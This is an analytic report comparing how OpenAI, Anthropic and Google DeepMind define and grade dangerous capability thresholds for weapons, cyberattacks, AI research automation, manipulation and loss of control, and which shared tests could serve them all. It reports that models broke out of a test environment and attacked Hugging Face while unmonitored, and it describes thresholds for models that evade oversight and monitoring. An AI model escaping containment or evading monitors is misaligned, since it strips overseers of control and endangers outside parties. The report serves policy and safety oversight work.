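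OpenAI does not specify in the threshold how hard a "reasonably hardened" target is. The threshold also refers to "existing" bottlenecks, so if a rival's public model has already removed one, a second model with the same ability arguably removes nothing. This problem arises because, as Anterola and colleagues record, OpenAI states no counterfactual for either cyber level.

OpenAI's definition of High also doesn't specify who is using the model. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does specify this, describing Tier 2 as substantial uplift "to small organizations". A model that multiplied the output of a state hacking unit but was too difficult for a small gang to use would be High, yet might not reach Tier 2.

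Anthropic has no cyber threshold in version 3.4, but it previously had a category for cyber risks. In version 2.2, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic recognized that a model able to enhance or automate sophisticated attacks could pose serious risks, but described the exact threshold and safeguards as "not clear at present". Version 3.0 removed the category without settling either.

Anthropic does have tiers for cyber offence in a separate compliance framework, which SB 53 requires. In a June 2026 proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) included offensive cyber operations among the risks that developers should have to test for. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member company has published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic, a founding member, now does so in its compliance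 framework but not in the thresholds of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anyone harmonizing cyber definitions would therefore have to use the compliance framework for Anthropic.

Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's level describe roughly the same harm, which makes a common floor there feasible. They find no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical at either of the other companies. This gap is awkward because the most capable models now need grading at that level.

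### Automated AI research

For this hazard, the definitions consist mainly of a description of how much the model does and a baseline. The other two of the four parts contain almost nothing, because the model helps the company that built it and no company quantifies the damage.

| Threshold | What the model does | Baseline | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps as much as giving every researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant" | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | None |
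| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | "Has been used to accelerate AI development", so that progress speeds up substantially | "historical rates" | None |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the rate of progress | Both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI | Anthropic observes or expects the doubling |
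| OpenAI, Critical | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Equivalent progress in 2024 | The speed-up must last several months |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Does all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI | The human team | "approximately comparable" cost |
| Anthropic, full substitution | Replaces all its research scientists and engineers | The human staff | At most five times the cost |

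Some of these thresholds concern research staff and others the speed of progress, and the two are not interchangeable. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, since researchers are only one of the inputs. To illustrate a doubled rate, it uses a year in which computing power and algorithms would each normally improve threefold, making systems effectively nine times stronger. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, making systems effectively 81 times stronger.

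The companies set different thresholds for speed. A developer whose rate of progress had tripled would cross Anthropic's threshold and presumably Google DeepMind's, but it would fall short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. It could still reach Critical if one of its models had become a superhuman research scientist.

The companies also differ in how much proof of causation they require. Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires AI use to be already "resulting in" faster progress. Anthropic's requires only an expectation of faster progress and a plausible link to automation, so it should be reached earlier. Google DeepMind's is easier to verify, but only after the fact. OpenAI's Critical level uses both approaches, with a superhuman agent as the leading indicator and the speed-up as the lagging one. That combination seems the best starting point for a shared definition,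 although the lagging indicator would be of little use to a treaty meant to secure models in advance.

If "any team" in Google DeepMind's automation level means whichever team one picks, the level requires about as much as Anthropic's threshold, which is replacing its whole research staff. If it means at least one team, it requires far less. The cost conditions also differ. A model that did everyone's work at three times what the staff cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's.

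Every company measures its models against itself, which is a bigger obstacle to a common scale. The same model might replace all the researchers at a start-up with twenty staff but fail to replace one specialized team at Google. The evidence is also internal. Google DeepMind tests for other hazards conservatively because attackers may work harder than it does to bring out a model's abilities. For AI research, it does not expect any outside group to try much harder than its own staff, so it may judge its research levels partly from its own progress. This reasoning is sound, but an outside assessor would need the company's internal records to check the grade.

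OpenAI's High threshold, which compares a model's impact to giving every researcher an assistant, has no current equivalent. Anthropic removed its nearest equivalent, the automation of a junior researcher's work, in version 3.0 of its policy. It now acknowledges that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds".

Anthropic's definition is also broader than the others, since it includes automated research in energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, though, the company evaluates models only on AI research, which it considers easier to assess and more likely to match current models' strengths.

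### Manipulation

Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation. It covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", with additional expected harm at a severe scale. The company calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

OpenAI had thresholds for persuasion until April 2025. The Critical threshold, as *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes it, was for a model whose content was "strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief.

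OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation again, listing influence operations and election interference among the risks it addresses. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and defines no tiers. It thinks monitoring after release handles many of these risks better than testing the model beforehand.

Anthropic leaves manipulation out, writing that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address concerns outside the framework.

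OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to disagree less about the facts of manipulation than about how to respond to them. Google DeepMind accepts that the harm builds up more slowly and that society can defend itself, so it requires only moderate security. For OpenAI, the same facts count against having a level at all, because it grades only hazards whose harm is immediate or irreversible. Persuasion is a poor candidate for an early common floor, since the companies would first have to agree on whether slow harm warrants a level.

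### Loss of control

When the hazard is a model escaping human control, there is no attacker for the model to help, so the baseline no longer applies. All three companies have written about this hazard, but each ranks it differently.

Anthropic sets a full threshold for sabotage by AI systems. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for acting on their own and for subterfuge. Anthropic considers the threshold met when such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The nearest example, in Anthropic's view, is a system inside an AI company that could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety.

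Google DeepMind ranks misalignment lower. Version 3.0 had a set of CCLs for misalignment, but in version 3.1 the only level specific to it is a Tracked Capability Level. A model reaches that level when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind then reassesses the risk periodically, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company.

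OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no levels for loss of control, only Research Categories such as sandbagging and "Undermining Safeguards". The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for it, which OpenAI calls exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. A Tier 2 model roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection by a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is escaping control.

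OpenAI's Tier 2 requires both competence and stealth, so a stealthy but otherwise mediocre model would not reach it, although it could reach Google DeepMind's level. Plausibility is enough to meet Anthropic's threshold, and a failure to rule something out is enough to meet Google DeepMind's, but Tier 2 describes a model that "demonstrates" the ability to evade detection. This is a weakness, since a model that can evade detection may also hide that ability.

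In practice, OpenAI has been more cautious than this wording requires. It says that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, and its first warning about Astra had the same basis. A shared definition could adopt "cannot rule out" as its standard of proof. This would cause false alarms, and more of them as models become harder to test.

OpenAI also handles part of this hazard as a cyber problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category in which High requires safeguards against a misaligned model, and these apply to large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI reasons that a model with strong hacking skills, if it could also pursue long tasks without direction, might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that the company uses to track every other risk.

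### The other nine companies

METR's survey of twelve companies shows whether the three are typical. Its December 2025 edition predates version 3 of Anthropic's framework and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's, but it still gives the best view of the rest of the industry. Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, and the other three, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, describe risks that they watch for.

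Biological or chemical weapons appear in the policies of eleven companies, all except Cohere. Cyber threats also appear in eleven, if Cohere's concern with malware counts. Automated AI research appears in only six: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Persuasion or manipulation appears in two, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's.

At least four other companies agree with the three on help for non-experts. Magic refers to a non-expert who could make "a viable pandemic agent", G42 to someone with "only introductory biology experience", and Meta to small groups of people with low or moderate skill. Microsoft has a similar threshold for people with, for example, a STEM education. These companies wrote their policies for different products and in several countries, though they had read one another's. A common floor for known weapons would therefore mostly record what at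 least seven companies already say.

At the higher levels of these policies, the same label can mean different things. Microsoft and OpenAI both have levels called High and Critical. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it substantially lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI would rate the same ability High, because its Critical level requires a new threat or full automation. Magic has one threshold for both helping non-experts with a pandemic agent and helping experts with a new one, while Anthropic and OpenAI have a separate threshold for each.

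In the table below, two definitions match if a model that meets one would nearly always meet the other. They match partly if they cover the same danger but would often classify the same model differently. A threshold has no counterpart if the other company has no threshold for that danger.

| Danger | Anthropic 3.4 and OpenAI 2 | OpenAI 2 and Google DeepMind 3.1 | Anthropic 3.4 and Google DeepMind 3.1 |
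|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Matching | Partly matching: training against resources, ability against expected harm | Partly matching: training against resources |
| New weapons | Partly matching: replacing a specialist against enabling an expert or automating the work | Without counterpart at Google DeepMind | Without counterpart at Google DeepMind |
| Cyberattacks at scale | Without counterpart at Anthropic | Partly matching: ability against expected harm | Without counterpart at Anthropic |
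| Autonomous attacks on many hardened systems | Without counterpart at Anthropic | Without counterpart at Google DeepMind | Neither has a threshold |
| AI research: an assistant for every researcher | Without counterpart at Anthropic | Without counterpart at Google DeepMind | Neither has a threshold |
| AI research: faster progress | Partly matching: twice the rate against five times | Partly matching: five times against "substantially" | Partly matching: twice the rate against "substantially" |
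| AI research: full automation | Partly matching: the whole staff against a superhuman agent | Partly matching: a superhuman agent against "any team" | Matching if "any team" means every team, apart from the cost limits |
| Manipulation | Neither has a threshold | Without counterpart at OpenAI | Without counterpart at Anthropic |
| Loss of control | Without counterpart in the Preparedness Framework; partly matching in the Frontier Governance Framework | Without counterpart in the Preparedness Framework; partly matching in the Frontier Governance Framework | Partly matching: access and reliance count only at Anthropic |

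## How similar models have been graded on different scales

The grades the companies have given their own models, much like their definitions, agree most on known biological weapons and least on AI research.

The table lists the main grades since April 2025. A grade is a finding if the company concluded that the model has or lacks the ability that defines the threshold. It is a precaution if the company applied a level's safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had that ability.

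Each company graded its own models, mostly with tests it chose, and no two companies graded the same model. The table can therefore show that companies reacted differently to models of roughly similar ability, but not which companies graded correctly.

| Hazard | Date | Model | Grade | Finding or precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Apr 2025 | OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | Below High | Finding |
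| | May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards | Precaution |
| | Jul 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High | Precaution |
| | Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Below uplift level 1 | Finding |
| | Sep 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Meets threshold for known weapons, not for new ones | Findings, the second "with some uncertainty" |
| | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High, not Critical | Precaution for High |
| Cyberattacks | Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High | Precaution |
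| | Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | High | Finding that it was not Critical |
| | Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None | No threshold existed |
| | Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | OpenAI was "treating" it as High |
| | Aug 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Possibly Critical | Precaution |
| | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Finding |
| | Sep 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | None | No threshold existed |
| | Nov 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Finding |
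| | Late 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Critical | Finding |
| AI research | Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Below both research levels | Finding |
| | Sep 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Threshold not met | Finding |
| | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Below High | Finding |
| | Nov 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Threshold not met | Finding, disputed |
| | Late 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Finding |

### Biology: from apparent disagreement to matching grades

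In April 2025 OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini, the first models it graded under version 2 of its framework, did not reach High for any hazard. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic training make a weapon. In July OpenAI took the same position on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses and runs software by itself. OpenAI treated the model as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

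In November 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro was below the company's uplift level for weapons. The model was newer than Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, and not obviously weaker. It may have been graded lower because it was worse at biology. But Google DeepMind's level also depends on expected harm, so the company could have found the same ability that its rivals found in their models and still given a lower grade. The published grades don't show which explanation is right.

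The clearest agreement came in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI graded their strongest released models two days apart. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. OpenAI rated Astra High but below Critical in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both companies placed their model between the lower and upper thresholds. This is good evidence that the scales can agree on known weapons, where their definitions were already closest.

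The agreement about new weapons is less solid, because the companies reached it in different ways. OpenAI gave Astra four tasks, such as predicting how small changes to a human protein would affect its function. With advice from outside experts, OpenAI set a provisional pass mark for each task, and Astra missed all four.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic instead asked teams of specialists to work on realistic projects with the model. According to Anthropic's results, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agrees that the model fell short of the threshold but wants to know what score would have crossed it. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether a model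 that passed OpenAI's tests would also have passed Anthropic's.

### Cyberattacks: a grade at one company and none at the other

In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity. Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview in the same month but had no cyber threshold to grade it against.

Anterola and colleagues compare the two models on one cyber range, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Both averaged 22 steps, but Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Mythos Preview's lead may be smaller than it looks, because ten attempts is a small sample and an earlier report that April recorded only three completions for it. But nothing in these results suggests that it was weaker than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI rated High.

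The same mismatch had appeared in February. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High, averaged about 11 steps on the range, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that month without a cyber grade, averaged 16. Neither finished the attack. OpenAI's High level is also wide, since it covered GPT-5.3-Codex as well as GPT-5.5, which completed the attack in a fifth of its attempts.

Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview, keeping it off general release and giving selected organizations access for defensive security work. It now releases models of this class in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has filters for dangerous requests, while direct access to Mythos, the same model with looser filters, is limited to vetted people and organizations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable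 5.2's filters block penetration testing (authorized practice attacks) and exploit writing. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead.

OpenAI similarly restricts Astra. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and a smaller group of approved security workers gets more access. A customer who wanted help breaking into a server would therefore face much the same obstacles at both companies, although only OpenAI had graded its model as dangerous.

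The grade matters more when a company wants to loosen its limits. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing. Anthropic considers the new filters just as robust, and the difference may be mostly harmless requests that the old filters wrongly blocked. But the Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so it sets no standard of protection for checking that claim.

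### What GPT-5.3-Codex's High grade required

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. That month, safety experts accused OpenAI of skipping one of the safeguards that the grade requires (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

The critics said that OpenAI had no protections against a misaligned model in large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI's summary of its framework lists such protections among the requirements for High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that this requirement applies only when hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated.

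The summary gives some support to both sides. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy when it explains the danger that a model could compromise the company's own infrastructure, but the requirement itself does not make long-range autonomy a condition. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguard, but a company that wants an exception to a safety rule should write it into the rule.

OpenAI continued to use the High grade. In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking became its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

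In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet OpenAI's condition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed this to the company having underestimated what the model could do. This is a serious problem for OpenAI's reading of its rule, because a safeguard that applies only once the company has noticed that a model can act alone will be absent whenever the company notices too late.

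Nobody in the February dispute questioned the grade, only what it required the developer to do next. Two countries that adopted OpenAI's definition of High word for word could have the same disagreement.

### Astra and the Critical level

The Hugging Face attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had already reached Critical. Johnson thought they had, on "a plain reading". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition. Johnson conceded the wording left room for doubt. One route to Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have included the most severe kind. The other requires a model to carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. This second route fits the attack better, though Hugging Face may not count as hardened.

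OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the grade. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 1 September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not given that grade to either model in the July attack.

Some of OpenAI's evidence on Astra came from its own specialists, who tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. In one test, it built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

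Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its successful attacks used previously unknown flaws. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A strict assessor with only Irregular's results might reasonably have left Astra at High. OpenAI chose the grade with more burdensome consequences, which is some evidence that companies don't always grade themselves leniently.

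OpenAI did not stop training completely. Its framework requires a halt at Critical only until the company has specified suitable safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical grade, it restarted a large training run for a future version of Astra. OpenAI itself judged that its new safeguards were good enough. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it writes that the changes caused great cost and delay to its research.

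Google DeepMind's single cyber level might well include Astra, but it would not distinguish Astra from a weaker model that also reached it. On the day OpenAI designated Astra Critical, Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it had released, and gave it no cyber grade under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Another Anthropic model may be closer to OpenAI's definition of Critical. According to Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*, a Czech news report, Anthropic says that an unreleased research model found flaws in five major platforms and turned them into working exploits. In Chrome, it combined four flaws so that loading a web page was enough to start a program outside the browser's protections. The five platforms could plausibly count as the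 "many hardened real-world critical systems" in OpenAI's definition. But nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the tests, the Windows attack only crashed the system remotely, and OpenAI's definition also requires that no human intervene. OpenAI's testers would have to examine the model before anyone could call it Critical on OpenAI's scale.

After GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also graded GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical, the blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Outside testers disagreed about how much GPT-6.2 Astra had improved. The UK AI Security Institute placed it at the frontier for cyber ability, while Irregular's results did not show an improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi suggests that OpenAI may need a higher level to test for.

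### AI research: similar models, opposite answers

In September 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic thought that its newest released model had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. OpenAI found that Astra solved 78% of a set of real bugs from its own experiments, which had taken researchers hours or days to fix, but this was still below its guideline for High. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 "well below" its human researchers and engineers. It also found that the model's effect on the pace of its research was in line with current trends, which rules out a doubling. METR's external testing was consistent with Anthropic's view. Google DeepMind's finding on Gemini 3 Pro is less comparable because it was ten months older and concerned an earlier generation of models.

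GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first externally released model to reach High in AI self-improvement, while Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not met its threshold. According to thezvi, Epoch AI, a research institute, found GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, nearly tied on its index of general capability.

Both companies could be right, because Anthropic has no threshold as low as OpenAI's High. A government comparing the two announcements might conclude that OpenAI's model was much better at AI research, although the difference could come entirely from the scales.

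The blogger thezvi disputes Anthropic's finding even by Anthropic's own threshold. A few days before thezvi's review, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, which is close to or above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. The blogger argues that Anthropic could not confidently deny an acceleration after that report.

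That objection is strong but not conclusive. METR's estimate was for a later internal model, not Mythos 5.2, though the two are reportedly close in ability. Faster research work also does not necessarily mean equally faster AI progress. Still, the estimate is close enough to the threshold that a flat "not met" looks too confident. A day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported in its securities filing that it had met the threshold, on grounds that went beyond that model.

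OpenAI's grades for AI research have had less outside scrutiny. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, points out that outside organizations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber abilities but not for self-improvement. The author wants independent bodies to decide when a model has crossed the self-improvement threshold, because the companies have a large commercial interest in continuing. OpenAI itself writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that it increasingly makes "consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

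### Grades based on "cannot rule out"

Precautionary grades make it harder to compare companies, because the same label can stand for a demonstrated ability or for a company's uncertainty.

OpenAI was unusually clear about Astra's cyber grade. It announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that the model met its Critical threshold, and 25 days later, after more testing, it reported that the model did. The precautionary announcement gave OpenAI a reason to tighten its controls before testing was finished, and outsiders could see when the assessment changed.

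In biology, OpenAI's precaution has lasted much longer. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025 because it was uncertain, and in September 2026 it was still treating Astra as High "precautionarily". Astra exceeded OpenAI's guideline on two of the four relevant tests. It exceeded a third only when OpenAI counted the model's refusals as successes, which the company does to avoid underestimating a model that has learned to decline dangerous questions. OpenAI also thinks that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies with human participants might still change its conclusion.

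The wording of a grade can become firmer without an obvious change in the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, said the company was "treating" GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity. A month later, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed the model at High. Its summary of the GPT-6.2 grades says the models "meet" the High threshold for biology, though according to thezvi their scores on the High-level tests had slipped slightly. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the firmer wording, but a reader who saw only the grades would think the company had learned something new.

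Anthropic does not apply the same standard of proof to every hazard. In May 2025 it gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for known weapons. In September 2026 it was uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the threshold for new weapons, but its best judgment was that the model had not. Under the 2025 standard, that uncertainty might have been enough for Anthropic to treat the model as having reached the threshold.

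## Whether the same tests could serve every company

Companies would have less room to grade by different standards if each tier were tied to one test that outsiders could run on any company's model. Grades would depend on published results and much less on how each company interprets its own wording.

Anterola and colleagues looked for tests in cybersecurity and biology that could serve every company. They took three requirements from a risk-modelling method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025. The best models must not already score near the top, because then their scores would be too similar to compare them. Other groups must have reproduced the results. The test must also be directly relevant to the real danger, so that a higher score means more risk.

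Few tests meet all three. Several companies use Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, but the best models already solve about 93% of it. CyberGym, which uses known flaws in real software, is still hard, with a best success rate of about 20% on the full set of 1,507 tasks. But when OpenAI ran part of it with its own testing software, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Two companies could therefore report CyberGym scores from tests of very different difficulty.

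### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The strongest candidate for a shared test is the 32-step cyber range on which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had the same average. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built it and calls it "The Last Ones". It simulates a network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

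Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this kind of test a threat simulation because it plays out a large part of an attack from start to finish. It is more informative than a quiz about hacking, since a model that knows every technique may still fail partway through an attack.

The table adds figures from two spring 2026 AISI posts, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, to those that Anterola and colleagues collected.

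| Model | Release | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Aug 2024 | 1.7, on a smaller budget | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Apr 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 or 3 of 10 |
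| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Apr 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |

The two counts for Mythos Preview differ because AISI tested two versions of the model. Its April post covered an early version, and Anthropic later gave it a newer one. Anterola and colleagues pair the newer version's six completions with the older one's average of 22 steps, so their table probably understates how far the newer one usually got. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and that selected organizations received the newer, stronger one. People who thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal had often seen results for the early version. A shared scale would therefore have to grade exact versions, since one product name can cover models of quite different ability.

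GPT-5.5's two counts are harder to reconcile. OpenAI's system card, a report published with the model, gave 2 successes in 10 attempts, while AISI's later post gave 3 in 10 without explaining the change. The difference could easily be luck. A model with a true success rate of 25% would succeed in exactly two of ten attempts about 28% of the time, and in exactly three about 25% of the time.

### Why the computing budget must be fixed

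A model uses computing power for every token, the small unit of text it reads or writes. With a higher token limit, it can explore more of the network and recover from more mistakes. AISI stops attempts on the range at 100 million tokens. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails ten times at 100 million tokens might succeed with a higher limit.

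If a treaty did not set a testing budget, a company could keep its model below the threshold by testing it with a small one. Even an honest company could change how models rank by choosing a different budget, because recent models benefit more than older ones from a larger budget, according to AISI.

Published results already mix token budgets. AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5 fifteen times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million, so its result of 0 completions in 15 runs is weaker evidence than it looks. The model completed only 11 steps on average and was probably far from finishing, but a treaty body could not count on every model falling so far short.

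Testers also have to agree on how to score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses data from the same range, but it groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and uses five runs per model. Two institutes that ran the same attack could report different numbers even if neither made a mistake.

### The proposed floor and its arithmetic

Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor based on this range. Every model would be tested with the same software and a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once its rate of full completions is "distinguishable from zero". They chose zero because no model released before 2026 had finished the attack.

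A confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fits the observed results, is meant to keep a single lucky run from settling the matter. The Clopper–Pearson method used here gives an interval of roughly 3% to 56% for a model that succeeds twice in ten attempts. The floor applies when the lower end of the interval is above zero.

However, the lower end of the usual 95% interval is above zero after even one success. With one success in *n* trials, it is 1 − 0.975^(1/*n*), or about 0.25% for ten trials and 0.05% for fifty. Because a model that could not finish the attack would never do so, one completion rules out a rate of zero. The interval therefore adds nothing to the simpler rule that the model has finished the attack at least once.

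If a single success triggers the floor, the outcome depends largely on the number of trials. A model that succeeds with probability *p* on each trial triggers the floor with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* in *n* independent trials.

| True success rate | Chance of triggering in 10 trials | Chance of triggering in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

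Anterola and colleagues require testers to fix the number of trials in advance but do not say what the number should be, which favors developers that run fewer trials. If a model succeeds in 5% of trials, a developer that registered ten trials would escape the floor more often than not, while one that registered fifty would very probably be caught.

They prefer zero to a cutoff such as 5% because someone would have to justify the 5%. But choosing the number of trials amounts to choosing a cutoff. With ten trials, a model has an even chance of triggering the floor if its true success rate is 6.7%, and with fifty trials, if its true rate is 1.4%.

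There is still a good case for a rule triggered by a single success, because attackers can also try again. A gang that attacks fifty similar companies with a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of getting into at least one. If governments accept this argument, they should work out how many attempts a realistic attacker would make and write that number of trials into the rule.

Alternatively, the floor could apply only when the lower end of the interval exceeds 5%. A model would then need at least three completions in ten trials, or seven in fifty, to trigger it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 5% would do so only about 1% of the time in either case, so testing more would no longer count against a company. Extra trials would make the test better at catching capable models. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would trigger the floor in 32% of ten-trial tests and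 90% of fifty-trial tests. However, some models that occasionally succeed would pass as safe.

GPT-5.5's two published counts fall on either side of the ten-trial line, which suggests that ten trials are too few for this version of the rule. They are also too few to clear a model, because zero completions in ten trials is consistent with a true completion rate as high as 31%. Anterola and colleagues' table nevertheless lists models with zero completions in ten as below 5%.

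The Last Ones also falls short of one of their own requirements, because as of July 2026 nobody had independently reproduced its results.

### A harder range, solved within months

Anterola and colleagues intend their floor as the lowest of several levels, with higher ones for models that discover software flaws on their own and for models that break into hardened targets. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, comes closer to testing for the highest level than The Last Ones does, because it has stronger security controls and its designers did not plant a route for the model to find.

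AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy cybersecurity test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while an unrelated fault cut one more short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. OpenAI had published that model's system card in July and GPT-6 Astra's in September, so the company's models went from passing no runs to passing every completed run in about two months.

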